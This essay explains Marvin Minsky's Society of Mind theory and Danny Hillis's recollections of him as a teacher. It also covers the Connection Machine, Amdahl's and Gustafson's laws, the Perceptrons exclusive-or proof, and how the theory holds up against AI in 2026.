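# Danny Hillis on Marvin Minsky and the Society of Mind

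## Minsky, Hillis and the theory that a mind is a society

Danny Hillis is an American inventor and computer scientist, best known for the Connection Machine, a 1980s computer in which tens of thousands of small processors worked on one problem at the same time. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, taught him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supervised his doctorate and became his friend. In Minsky's best-known theory, the Society of Mind, a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent alone.

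### Two careers

Minsky grew up in New York City, the son of an eye surgeon, and studied mathematics at Harvard and Princeton. In 1951 he built a machine of about four hundred vacuum tubes that imitated a network of nerve cells and could simulate a rat learning its way through a maze. Minsky (1996) recalled in *Smart Machines* that the machine never learned to solve some problems, and that making the network larger sometimes made the results worse. He turned to other methods. He joined MIT in 1958, and a year later he and the mathematician John McCarthy started the project that grew into the MIT AI Lab. For about a decade he ran the lab jointly with Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had spent five years studying child development with the psychologist Jean Piaget. Minsky won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 1969. His book *The Society of Mind* came out in 1986.

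Hillis came to MIT in the 1970s and earned a degree in mathematics in 1978. As an undergraduate he worked under Papert on computers for children, and as a graduate student at the AI Lab, where Minsky became his teacher, he built robot arms and a touch-sensitive robot skin. His doctoral thesis described the Connection Machine, and he co-founded Thinking Machines to build and sell it. Minsky was also a founder. Hillis went to Disney in 1996 as a vice president for research and development, left to co-found the design firm Applied Minds in 2000, and co-founded a second firm, Applied Invention, in 2015. In the postscript to his book, Minsky lists Hillis both among the people who reviewed drafts and among the students who supplied ideas.

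### How to build a tower without knowing what a tower is

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) set out to explain how intelligence could come from parts that have none. He called these parts agents. The book's glossary defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself, even if the joint behavior of many agents is hard to understand. Minsky's agents are far smaller than the AI systems now called agents, which carry out whole tasks by taking actions in several steps. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, compares the size of one of Minsky's agents to that of a single subroutine in a computer program.

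The book's main example is a child stacking blocks. Minsky supposes that the child's mind contains an agent named Builder, which makes towers only by turning on three other agents: Begin, which chooses a place for the tower; Add, which puts on another block; and End, which checks whether the tower is high enough. Adding a block is still too big a job for one simple process, so Add turns on Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to pick out a block. Get uses Move and Grasp to bring the hand to the block and close on it, and Put uses Move and Release to set the block on top. The jobs are divided further until they reach agents that drive the muscles of the arm and fingers.

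Builder seems from the outside to know how to build towers, but inside it are a few switches that turn one another on and off, none of which contains any knowledge of towers. Minsky calls Builder an "agency" when it is seen as a working whole, with everything under it, and an agent when it is seen as one component. As an agent, "it cannot know anything at all". He compares it to a steering wheel, which a driver treats as a thing that turns the car and a mechanic treats as one part that turns a shaft that turns a gear.

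If any agent needs intelligence to do its job, the theory has explained nothing, because it has only moved the mind to a smaller place. Minsky compared such a theory to the nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that had a man hidden inside. To avoid this, the theorist has to replace any agent that does something complicated with a group of agents that do simpler things. Minsky warned readers to expect some disappointment, since each part looks dull once it is small enough.

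To predict what Builder will do, one must know which agent turns on which, as well as the names of agents such as Find, Get and Put. These connections need not form a strict hierarchy. To decide whether a scene contains two blocks or three, See may need Move to push the front block aside, while Move may need See to check that nothing is in the arm's way. Each then works for the other at the same time, which a hierarchy does not allow. Minsky's solution is memory, which keeps track of unfinished jobs so that the same agents can serve several jobs in a loop.

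In the theory, memory works through agents called K-lines. A K-line's only function is to turn on a particular set of other agents. When a child solves a problem, a new K-line attaches to the agents that were active at the time, and turning it on later returns the mind to a similar state. Singh points out that the K-line may also record the false starts and surprises along the way, so turning it on can bring these back as well as the solution.

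An appendix to the book considers how so many agents could communicate. Connecting every agent to every other would take more wiring than fits in a head, so Minsky imagines a billion agents with only thirty links each. Each agent can reach thirty others in one step, about a thousand (30 × 30) in two and about a million in four, so six or seven steps are enough to reach the whole billion. He adds that random links would not help much, because two randomly linked agents would rarely have anything useful to pass on. He proposes a layout like that of real brains, which have dense local connections and a smaller number of long bundles.

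### What happens when Builder and Wrecker disagree

Children also like to knock towers down, so Minsky adds an agent named Wrecker. Wrecker needs a tower to smash and may even activate Builder to get one. The two agents conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not yet for Builder.

No higher agent decides between Builder and Wrecker, and their conflict over the tower ends because the child moves on to something else. Minsky proposes a Principle of Noncompromise, under which the longer a conflict lasts among the agents below a given agent, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. Builder and Wrecker both belong to Play-with-Blocks, whose rivals are Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. A long stalemate over the tower weakens Play-with-Blocks, and the child may pick up a doll. If the conflict continues, it also weakens Play, the agent one level higher, and then Eat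 or Sleep can take over.

Minsky uses the same mechanism to explain why a tired child sometimes kicks a tower on the way to bed. Once Play has lost control, it no longer holds Wrecker back, and Wrecker needs to stay active for only one more second to finish its work. Minsky also offers other explanations, including that the kick shows the parents how the child feels about stopping.

Minsky admitted that the principle looks extreme, since sensible human managers try to settle quarrels before they spread. He replied that single agents are too simple to bargain, and that only large agencies could make something like a deal, in which Wrecker waits for one more block in return for a louder crash. As evidence, he cited the everyday experience that people ignore small distractions while work goes well and give in to them once they are stuck. This is a fair observation, but a simple theory of tiredness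 or boredom would also predict it.

### Why no single principle, and why easy things are hard

Builder began as a real program. In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students combined a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a robot that could build with children's blocks. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, written for the Defense Department agency that paid for the work, shows how quickly it progressed. A few years earlier, the group had been proud when the computer could see one well-lit, isolated cube well enough to add it to a tower. By the year before the proposal, the machine could look at a pile of blocks that partly hid one another, take the pile apart and rebuild it in mirror image.

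Minsky concluded from the project that no single method of seeing worked. In *Smart Machines* he describes how one researcher tried to find the edges of objects, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others belonged to a decoration on the surface. Another tried to find surfaces by their texture and shading, which worked only some of the time. The robot improved only when the group gave it several methods at once, and even then it was not really reliable. He thought people also use several methods, but do it better. A person can recognize a friend by face, voice, posture, gait or hair, so the failure of any one of these hardly matters.

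At the time this went against a respectable view of how to build a thinking program. Singh quotes Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality", moving through its goals like an explorer through a landscape. Minsky came to believe that subtasks would overwhelm such a program. He also thought psychologists suffered from "physics envy", the hope of finding a few laws of thought as powerful as Newton's laws of motion. He argued that physics has few laws because the universe happens to be like that, but brains come from evolution, which adds a part to fix a fault and later adds another to fix the faults of the first. Near the end of the book he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." He expected an account of the mind to need hundreds of smaller theories, perhaps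 thousands.

His evidence from anatomy is weaker than he makes it sound. He points to the hundreds of parts listed in the index of any large neuroscience textbook and asks why a brain built on a few principles would need them. But many different parts could still learn in the same way. The robot is better evidence, at least about the methods his group tried.

The block-building project is also the source of the saying that easy things are hard, which is the title of one of the book's short chapters. Minsky meant that the things every small child can do turned out to be harder to program than the puzzles and games that adults find difficult. For example, no adult would think of stating the rule that one must not pull a block out of the tower to put it on top, but a program has to have it in some form. To follow the rule, the program needs to identify which blocks are already in use, which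 depends on its goal. Real towers also sway, and a builder has to work out whether the last block was placed too roughly or the foundation is bad. Minsky and Papert ended up with hundreds of small programs, and wondered whether even a thousand such skills would be enough to fill a pail with sand.

Minsky thought these skills feel easy because people learn them in infancy, build others on top of them and lose all access to the bottom layers. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote. People notice a simple process that goes wrong far more readily than a complicated one that runs smoothly, so introspection is a bad guide to which mental tasks are simple. He added that expert skill may require a great deal of knowledge, but usually in only a few forms, while common sense requires many forms at once.

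### The objection that the theory cannot be tested

Critics of *The Society of Mind* usually complain that it offers many sketches and very few predictions that could turn out false. The science journalist John Horgan spent a day with Minsky at MIT in 1993. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) recalls that Minsky began to explain how anyone could verify a model of the mind and lost his way "in a heap of sentence fragments". Singh, who worked at MIT and admired the theory, found that few people had tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky had scattered the working mechanisms through the text in fragments.

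Minsky anticipated this complaint. In the postscript he says that he made "literally hundreds of assumptions", and that he cut words like "possibly" and every reference to scientific evidence because marking each guess as a guess would have been tedious. He asks readers to treat the book as an adventure story for the imagination and its ideas as tools for making theories. He argues that physicists do well to assume as little as possible, but that psychology does not yet have a framework for deciding which assumptions to drop, and that none of its present theories is likely to last long. In an earlier paper, which Singh quotes, he answered colleagues who wanted more detail by saying that the details of a theory don't matter if machines that use it cannot be made to think.

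Minsky eventually gave Horgan two tests. One was to build a machine based on the theory and see whether it could start as a baby and grow up by watching movies and playing with things. The other was to wait for a brain scanner that could show every neuron, then compare the theory with the scans. Success in the first would prove that such a design is enough to produce a mind, but not that human minds have it. The second would bear on human minds, but somebody would first have to say which cells make up an agent like Find. Neither test was possible in 1993. Minsky's defense is reasonable for a young science, but it would work equally well for almost any other collection of plausible sketches. The parts of the book that rest on the robot are better supported, because he and his students had tried the simpler methods on it and watched them fail.

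Minsky died in Boston on 24 January 2016, at the age of 88. Hillis spoke publicly about him that year in tributes and long interviews.

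## What Hillis said about Minsky as a teacher and about his laboratory

Hillis spoke to reporters within a day of Minsky's death. "Marvin taught me how to think," he told the New York Times for its obituary, Rifkin's *Marvin Minsky, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2016). Hillis says of the theory in Reuters' *Artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky dead at 88* (2016) that Minsky had worked out that thinking is "an embarrassing mess of dumb things that work together". Edge's *Remembering Minsky* (2016), an online memorial page dated 26 January, lists Hillis as a contributor.

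A new MIT publication, the Journal of Design and Science, dedicated its first issue to Minsky, and Hillis signed the dedication on 2 February. Hillis (2016), in *JoDS Issue 1*, compares Minsky to Yoda, the teacher in the Star Wars films, and calls him "an impish sage". He writes that Minsky could challenge a foolish idea without making its owner feel like a fool. TED Blog's *‘An impish sage’* (2016) reports that Hillis repeated both the comparison and the compliment on 16 February at the TED conference in Vancouver. He was also on the program of MIT Media Lab's *Celebrating Marvin Minsky* (2016), a memorial event on 17 March.

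The tributes of January and February are short and admiring. The later interviews are more informative. Hillis had moved back to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2015, after nearly two decades in California, and he and Minsky had visited each other often. In Xconomy's *Danny Hillis on Boston vs. CA, Last Days With Minsky*, published on 11 May, Hillis says that Minsky "was very much himself" until close to the end. In October the documentary producer Christopher Sykes recorded Hillis's life story for Web of Stories, a video archive, with the writer George Dyson also listening. In that recording Hillis also talks about the locked doors and Minsky's coldness.

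### Into a locked building

Hillis came to MIT in 1974 considering neurobiology. Jerry Lettvin, a neurophysiologist there, talked him out of it and told him to meet Minsky, a hero of his whom he had never expected to meet. The AI Lab was in a separate building in Technology Square, and its rooms required a special key, so Hillis slipped in behind somebody else. He could not find Minsky, but he found the library and read the lab's funding proposals there, hoping to find out why the lab might need him.

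In one proposal to the National Science Foundation, the researchers predicted that every school would some day have a computer, a bold prediction when computers were still large and expensive. They admitted that they did not know how children too young to read could use one. Hillis thought of a system in which children would give instructions by arranging blocks and cards with pictures on them. The idea got him an appointment with Papert, the lab's co-director, who hired him to build a device called the slot machine, which a child programmed by putting cards into slots. Hillis told Web of Stories that it worked, and that he was most moved by watching autistic children who could not read or speak respond to it.

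He still had not met Minsky, who was never in his office. People told Hillis that Minsky came in at night and worked in the basement on a computer he was building. By then Hillis had a key, presumably because of the job. In *How I met Marvin Minsky*, Hillis describes going down one night, finding Minsky at work with some students and being too awed to speak. He looked through the circuit diagrams for something clever to say and noticed a design error. Minsky said, "Yes, fix it." Hillis corrected the diagram and pointed out that the machine would need rewiring too, so Minsky told him to rewire it. Then Hillis found another mistake. After a while he stopped asking and kept redesigning the computer, and Minsky came to assume that Hillis worked for him.

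Hillis had told this story in print nine years earlier, in a tribute for Minsky's eightieth birthday, and he told it again to Xconomy in May 2016. All three versions include the basement, the error, the order to fix it and Minsky's assumption at the end, but smaller details differ. In 2007 Minsky gives him the next repair and explains how the circuit should work, while in October 2016 Hillis finds the next error himself. In May he mentions that Minsky gave the order before asking his name.

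Neither of the shorter versions mentions the key or the job with Papert. Without them, Hillis appears to be a shy freshman who wandered into a famous laboratory at night and joined it by being useful. In the longer version he was already on the staff, having sneaked through a door and found a gap in a grant proposal. In Ferriss's *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)*, a 2024 interview, Hillis says he already knew when he went to MIT that he wanted to work for Minsky. That remark leaves out Lettvin and neurobiology. People trim their favorite stories, and there is little reason to doubt the scene in the basement, but the October 2016 account is better evidence about the lab.

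By 2007 Hillis had come to see the episode as a fairly normal job interview by Minsky's standards. Lots of people hung around saying clever things, he said, but Minsky paid attention to those who did something useful.

### Two proofs that e to the power iπ is −1

The best example of Minsky's teaching is a story from Hillis's first year, which Hillis tells in *Marvin Minsky's intellectual generosity*. Hillis had just come across the equation e^(πi) = −1, which he says fascinates all MIT students. Here e is a number, about 2.718, that turns up wherever something grows in proportion to its own size, and i is the square root of −1. He went to Minsky's office and asked why the equation was true. Minsky gave him a geometrical proof, and Hillis thanked him and said he understood. Minsky told him that he did not, because he understood it in only one way, and proved it again with a Taylor series.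 Hillis does not give the details of either proof, but both are standard.

The geometrical proof puts the ordinary numbers on a horizontal line and the multiples of i on a vertical one, so that 3 + 2i is the point three steps to the right of zero and two steps up. Multiplying a number by i turns its point a quarter of a circle around zero, so 1 moves to i, and i moves to −1. If a point's position at time t is e^(it), the ordinary rule for the rate of change of an exponential makes its velocity i times its position. The velocity is therefore always at right angles to the line from zero to the point, so the point's distance from zero never changes and it moves in a circle. It starts at e^0, which is 1, so the circle has a radius of 1 and the point moves at a speed of 1. By time π it has traveled a distance of π, which is half the circumference, and reached −1.

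The second proof needs no picture. A Taylor series writes a function as an endless sum of powers, and the series for the exponential is

e^x = 1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + x⁴/4! + …

where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Put iπ in place of x. Since i² is −1, i³ is −i and i⁴ is 1 again, every second term loses its i, and the signs alternate. The terms without an i are 1 − π²/2! + π⁴/4! − π⁶/6! + …, which is the series for the cosine of π, or −1. The other terms add up to i times the sine of π, which is zero. A pocket calculator is enough to check the first sum. Its running totals are 1, −3.93, 0.12, −1.21, −0.98, −1.002 and −0.9999.

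Each proof explains something the other leaves unclear. The circle shows why π appears in the equation, which looks like a coincidence in the series. The series shows what an imaginary power could mean, because we can put an imaginary number into the sum even though we can't multiply e by itself an imaginary number of times. The proofs are not fully independent, since both rest on the same fact about how the exponential function grows, but a student who had forgotten one could still recover the result from the other.

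Alan Kay, a computer scientist and friend of Minsky's, quoted the principle to Rifkin in almost the same words as Hillis, and another colleague had recalled a version of it in 2007. The principle also matches what Minsky concluded from the block-building robot, which improved only when it had several ways of seeing. Patrick Winston, a student of Minsky's who took over the AI Lab from him, connected the principle to Minsky's theory of mind in an obituary, *Marvin L. Minsky (1927–2016)*. Minsky believed, Winston (2016) wrote, that a person with only one way to think about something has no recourse when stuck. Hillis tells the story as an example of Minsky's generosity, without connecting it to the theory. Minsky had answered a freshman's question and then kept going until the answer connected to other things the freshman knew.

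### Arguing with Minsky

The claim Hillis repeated most often that year was "He taught me to think." He said it to the New York Times in January, in the dedication in February and again in October, when he added that he meant it literally. He mostly describes arguing with Minsky, and never set out a method that Minsky taught. Minsky challenged whatever a student believed and was delighted when the student contradicted him, which Hillis says he spent a great deal of time doing. Some of this took place at the Minskys' home, where Hillis lodged while Minsky was writing *The Society of Mind*. Hillis recalls in *Marvin Minsky writes Society of Mind* that they discussed each new chapter the next day.

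Winston writes that Minsky had a short attention span and would guess the rest of an idea after hearing the start of it. Winston once suggested running intelligent machines in a simulation to make sure they were not dangerous before releasing them. "Oh," said Minsky, "and we're the simulation?", which was the joke Winston had been working up to. Minsky then added that the simulation did not seem to be going very well.

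Winston and Hillis had discussed this habit years before, and Winston recalled the conversation in 2007. Both had gone to Minsky with an idea they thought was great and found that his wrong guess at it was better. Hillis suggested that something similar might happen when people talk to themselves, with a half-formed phrase calling up a better thought than the one that produced it. Winston compared this to the way Minsky's K-lines bring back an earlier state of mind. Both men told the story as praise, though a student who wanted help with the original idea might have liked the habit less.

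Minsky also taught by handing out problems he could not solve himself. In IIIM's *Marvin Minsky (1927–2016)*, a former student remembers that the class had to choose essay topics from a long list of questions. Minsky told the class that the right answer to any one of the questions might unlock the secrets of intelligence. The student admired him greatly but also calls him a harsh critic.

### Shannon, Heinlein and other introductions

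Hillis says he realized only much later how unusual it was for a professor to share his friends. Through Minsky, he got Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on his thesis committee and met Barney Oliver, who ran research at Hewlett-Packard. In Web of Stories' *The great people surrounding Marvin Minsky*, Hillis describes a conference at which NASA asked a group of eminent people what it should do after the space shuttle. Minsky brought Hillis, who was probably still an undergraduate, and Hillis took part in the discussions. He also met and became friends with the statistician John Tukey, co-inventor of the fast Fourier transform, a fast method for computers to split a signal into its frequencies.

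The novelist Robert Heinlein was at the conference too. Hillis told him that he had gone to MIT because of Heinlein's book *Have Space Suit – Will Travel*. "I'm not responsible for your life, kid," Heinlein replied. Other science fiction writers, including Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Theodore Sturgeon, came to Minsky's house, and Minsky made sure Hillis knew when to expect them.

These introductions are stronger evidence of what Minsky did for his student than the remarks about learning to think, because they are specific events at which other people were present. They do not show that Minsky did as much for every student. Hillis says that Minsky arranged for the writers to meet his students, but the NASA invitation sounds like a favor to one student.

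### How open the laboratory was

Winston calls the AI Lab "an egalitarian utopia". He writes that Minsky did not seem to notice anyone's looks, gender, age or rank, and cared only about a person's ideas and abilities. Hillis similarly wrote in February 2016 that Minsky made little distinction between students and colleagues. Hillis's own history supports these accounts on age and rank, since Minsky let him rewire his computer when he was an unknown undergraduate. His stories can't confirm the claim about gender, because every scientist and writer he names as someone Minsky introduced him to was a man.

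But the building was locked, so the equality Winston describes applied only to people who could get in. Hillis, who was eighteen, first got in by following someone through the door, and he got in regularly only after Papert gave him a job. There may have been good reasons for the lock, given what computers cost. Minsky later limited entry to a course he taught, too. The former student who remembered the list of questions says that applicants first had to prove they had read Minsky's book, and that about thirty people took the course that year.

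Hillis's least flattering comment is about Minsky's manner. In *Marvin Minsky's warmth and kindness*, Hillis says that Minsky in those days pretended to be logical and unemotional, and had a habit that Hillis calls "treat your students like minions". This seems at odds with the February dedication, and Hillis does not try to reconcile the two. They probably describe different things. Minsky would let a student contradict him about anything technical, but he gave orders freely and did not discuss feelings. The scene in the basement fits both descriptions, since he trusted a stranger with his machine and put him to work without asking his name.

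Hillis recalls sitting in the lab during an unhappy period when Minsky came over and gave him a double concave lens. "Here, this makes things look smaller," Minsky said. Hillis says this was the closest Minsky ever came to getting involved in his emotional life, and that he always appreciated it. Minsky became much warmer with him in old age.

Other people found Minsky difficult for other reasons. In a 2012 interview quoted by Reuters, Winston said that Minsky could be intimidating without meaning to be, because he was such a genius. Before Horgan visited MIT in 1993, colleagues warned him that Minsky might be "defensive, even hostile", especially if asked about the declining fortunes of AI or his own theories. Horgan found him edgy, and heard him say that the AI Lab was no longer a serious research institution. Minsky had joined MIT's Media Lab four years earlier. The warnings were about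 how he might treat a journalist asking awkward questions at a bad time for the field, so they are weak evidence of how he treated students in the 1970s. On the same day, Horgan saw him meet a doctoral student who was nervous about her oral examination. Minsky told her she shouldn't be, and gently pressed his forehead against hers.

Almost all the evidence that the laboratory was open comes from people who did well in it. Winston later ran it, and Hillis left with a doctorate and a company that Minsky co-founded. Hillis said that many other people hung around, said clever things and got no attention, but obituary writers don't usually contact them.

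## What Hillis kept of the theory, and the computer he built

Hillis had a room in Minsky's house and read *The Society of Mind* as Minsky wrote it, in printouts of a page or two that Minsky left out for him overnight. Hillis said in October 2016 that he could not imagine reading the book from cover to cover without a day-long conversation with Minsky between chapters. He was praising the density of the ideas, but most readers could not discuss the book with Minsky as they read.

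It is hard to tell how much Hillis changed the book. Minsky thanks him along with ten other reviewers of drafts and 26 other students, and credits a particular idea to Winston but none to Hillis. Minsky also thanks Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, which had helped fund his research for several years.

### The verdict of 2006

In MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006), published while Minsky was still alive, an interviewer asked Hillis how his philosophy of AI differed from Minsky's. Hillis replied that his own philosophy of AI, if he had one, started with Minsky's. He quoted Minsky's saying that the brain is a kludge, engineers' slang for a clumsy assembly of parts that somehow works. He said that Minsky was "surely wrong on most of the details", but that the big picture of many different, loosely coupled and partly independent processes was "basically right".

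Hillis kept the most general part of the theory, which is also the hardest to refute. He did not say which details he thought were wrong. Minsky had little reason to object, since he did not expect any theory of his time to last long.

Minsky had described the loose coupling more precisely in *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Navy's research office, which funded him (Minsky, 1988). He argues that the large agencies of a mind use different internal languages, so one agency cannot understand how another works and can only learn to exploit the other's effects. A managing agency sees summaries from the agencies below it, because the details would overwhelm it. Agencies of this kind need few connections to one another, and Minsky, who had a real machine in mind, conjectured that the number of wires per processor would level off as a machine of this design grew.

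### A computer with 65,536 processors

In an ordinary computer of the early 1980s, one processor worked through the contents of a large memory one piece at a time. Hillis's design spread tiny processors throughout the memory. The first Connection Machine went on sale in 1986 with up to 65,536 processors. Each processor handled one bit at a time and had enough memory for about 500 letters of text.

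Each of the machine's 4,096 chips held sixteen processors. Each chip can be labeled with a string of twelve 0s and 1s, so that a wire joins two chips whenever their labels differ in exactly one digit. Every chip therefore had twelve neighbors. At each step, a message moved to a neighbor whose label matched the destination's in one more digit, so it could reach any chip in twelve steps or fewer. Minsky's calculation about a billion agents with thirty links each depends on the same fact, that a few links per part can connect a very large system. But Minsky wanted dense local wiring and a few long bundles, as in a brain, while Hillis's network was regular throughout.

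In August 2016, Hillis explained the machine's name to the artist Tamiko Thiel, who had led the design of its casing. He said he wanted to simulate both neural networks and semantic networks (Thiel, 2016, *Danny Hillis interview*). A neural network is a program of simple linked units whose connection strengths change as it trains on examples. A semantic network stores facts by representing things as nodes and the relations between them as links. In both, the connections hold the information.

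Programs for the machine used what programmers now call map and reduce. Suppose each processor holds one animal and its links, and someone wants to count the gray animals. In the map step, the machine broadcasts one instruction to every processor, which writes 1 if its animal has a link to "gray" and 0 if it doesn't. In the reduce step, a second network adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of values, so 65,536 values become one total after sixteen rounds. A single processor would need 65,535 additions, one after another.

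Google later built its search engine on a system called MapReduce. Hillis told Thiel that this was no coincidence, because Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been an early Connection Machine programmer. Brin may well have brought the idea to Google, but map and reduce were already standard operations in Lisp, the usual programming language of AI laboratories, so Google's engineers could have learned them elsewhere.

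In his postscript, Minsky describes the machine as designed "for embodying societies of mind". But all the processors carried out the same instruction at the same moment, while a society of mind needs many different agents. Minsky wrote in his Navy report that this restriction is serious for most programs but matters much less when the knowledge is in the connections. His own agents Builder and Add fit this answer, since both are little more than switches and differ mainly in what they turn on.

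In the same report, Minsky says it is "no accident" that the machine suits the theory, because the two "developed in the same environment". This claim is more cautious than the postscript's and probably more accurate. When Hillis explained in August and October 2016 why he had built the machine, he talked about brains and networks and did not give the Society of Mind as its purpose.

### Amdahl's law and the reply to it

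Many computer engineers thought that a machine like this would waste most of its processors. They relied on an argument that Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, had made in 1967. In almost any job, some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and extra processors can't speed those steps up. Let s be the share of the time that these serial steps take on one processor, and let N be the number of processors. Even if the rest of the work divides perfectly,

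speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 5 percent of it is serial, the serial steps take five hours on any machine. The other 95 hours of work, spread over 65,536 processors, take about five seconds. The whole job therefore takes about five hours and five seconds, a speed-up of 19.99. With only 1,000 processors the speed-up would be 19.6, so the other 64,536 processors would add almost nothing.

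Hillis told Ferriss in 2024 that the proof was pretty convincing and that he could not have said at the time what was wrong with it. But he knew that the brain worked, even though its parts are much slower than transistors, so he concluded that something had to be wrong with the argument. The brain's example was a good reason to build a machine for recognizing patterns, which brains do well, but a weaker reason to expect a useful general computer. Hillis recalled thinking that he might not get one.

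He found the flaw later. Amdahl's argument assumes that people will run the same problem on the bigger machine, when in practice they run a bigger problem. John Gustafson, a computer scientist, put this reply into a formula in 1988. Let s′ be the share of its time that the *parallel* machine spends on serial steps. Then

speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

Suppose a run takes an hour on all 65,536 processors, and three minutes of it, or 5 percent, are serial. One processor would need the same three minutes for the serial part, plus 65,536 times the other fifty-seven minutes. The speed-up is 0.05 + 0.95 × 65,536, or about 62,000.

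Amdahl's formula is still correct, because the two 5 percents are shares of different running times. On one processor the larger job would take about seven years, and three minutes is less than a ten-thousandth of one percent of that. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 62,000. The disagreement is over how much the serial steps grow with the problem. If they hardly grow, as in searching a larger collection of text, Hillis is right. He accepts that Amdahl's limit still applies when someone wants the answer to one small problem sooner.

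Minsky's part in the design is hard to isolate. Hillis says he realized while studying under Minsky that AI would need big parallel computers. He was convinced they could work because of the example of the brain, and they had become possible to build because engineers had just learned to fit several processors on one chip. He told MIT Technology Review that he was only one of many people who developed massively parallel computing. But Minsky, who had built a network of artificial nerve cells five years before Hillis was born, may be partly why Hillis looked to the brain as an example.

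### What one layer cannot do

The Connection Machine did not produce the neural networks that Hillis had hoped for. Thinking Machines used to show visitors a program that recognized a hammer and a pair of pliers, which he remembers as "pretty crude". In Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, he estimates that he had increased the number of simulated neurons perhaps 10,000-fold but still needed a thousand to a million times as many. Customers instead used the machines for chip design, text search and seismic data.

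For Hillis, this shortage of computing power explains why neural networks took so long to succeed. Other people blame Minsky. In 1969 he and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. The best-known example of their limits is "exclusive or", which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A one-layer network multiplies the inputs x and y by weights a and b, and gives 1 if ax + by is greater than a threshold t. No choice of a, b and t works:

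- Two 0s must give 0, so t cannot be negative.
- Either input alone must give 1, so a and b are both greater than t, and a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t.
- Two 1s must give 0, so a + b is at most t, which contradicts the line before.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third subtracts the second output from the first. Exclusive or equals x + y − 2xy, and a weighted sum of x and y cannot produce the product xy. Minsky and Papert's general method was to turn questions about networks into questions about polynomials like this one. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, used the same method in his research.

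In *Marvin Minsky*, a tribute from January 2016, Aaronson calls the book notorious for "killing neural net research for a decade". He blames people who misread theorems about single-layer networks or read too much into them. Hillis gave Thiel a gentler account, saying that Minsky had proved that one layer could not do much and that networks would need more, that the training methods were well understood, and that the computers were too slow.

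Hillis is right about the theorem and the computers, but too generous about the training. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, did not become widely known until 1986, and it might have spread sooner if more people had been working on the problem. His explanation is much stronger for the years after 1986, because researchers had the method and a Connection Machine and still got little further than the hammer. The charge against the book remains unresolved for the 1970s. Minsky wrote in 1988 that the experiments had needed more computation than anyone had until recently, that rival methods had progressed faster, and that there were also "more fundamental reasons".

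Minsky never thought such networks were useless. In the glossary of *The Society of Mind*, he says that simple perceptrons can do much more when arranged into societies, where some learn to recognize relations among the patterns others have found.

### Recognition, reasoning and common sense

By August 2016, graphics chips, which Hillis calls "little Connection Machines", were running neural networks thousands of times faster than his biggest computer had. He told Thiel that pattern recognition was "kind of a solved problem" for anyone with a big enough machine, but he did not think it was all there was to intelligence. Recognition combines many pieces of weak evidence into one conclusion, as when he recognized George Dyson sitting in front of him. Reasoning follows chains of facts and symbols, and he thought semantic networks suited it better.

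His example was Google, which by then ran two searches for each query. One matched keywords, and the other used a huge semantic network that Google had developed after buying Metaweb, a company Hillis had started. Thiel suggested that neural networks must have trained the semantic one. Hillis said the two were different, but that neural networks might in principle be able to hold such facts, and that this could be one of the next developments.

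That guess was better than his division between recognition and reasoning. The language models of 2026 are neural networks that store facts, recognize images and reason through long problems. Recognition and reasoning may still be different processes in people, but one kind of program can now do both.

Thiel also reminded Hillis of Minsky's view that easy things are hard. Hillis thought history had proved Minsky right. He said that most of AI lies in the difference between a toaster and a two-year-old, and much less in the difference between a two-year-old and an expert. Machines learned to beat chess champions well before they could reliably tell a cat from a dog. But one general method, training a large network on many examples, was eventually enough to tell cats from dogs, whereas Minsky had concluded from his block-building robot that seeing would take a collection of different methods.

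### The theory and the AI of 2026

Minsky made at least one prediction that researchers can test with today's AI. In the Navy report, he expected a single, highly connected network to have trouble learning several kinds of task, and he expected the interference between tasks to get worse as the network grew. He compared it to a gene whose product serves both the heart and the brain, where any change that improves one organ is likely to harm the other. He wrote that enthusiasts would disagree and that it was too early to know who was right.

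The enthusiasts were right. One large network can now write software, translate, answer chemistry questions and prove theorems, and larger networks have generally handled this mix of tasks better. This counts against the part of the theory that Hillis kept, because engineers train all the connections of such a network together and do not design separate agencies with their own internal languages. Some networks do have internal divisions, but these develop in training and share a common internal code. DeepSeek-R1, for example, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion adjustable numbers, uses only a small fraction of them for any one word. The theory's more basic claim, that intelligence can come from parts that have none, has held up very well, though the early neural-network researchers believed it too.

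Teams of AI agents look more like a society. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of many language-model modules that run at the same time, exchange messages and share a record of the situation. The paper calls it a practical realization of Minsky's theory. The system resembles Hillis's loosely coupled processes, but every module relies on a language model that can already plan and converse. It therefore still doesn't meet Minsky's standard of explaining intelligence by parts that are not themselves intelligent.

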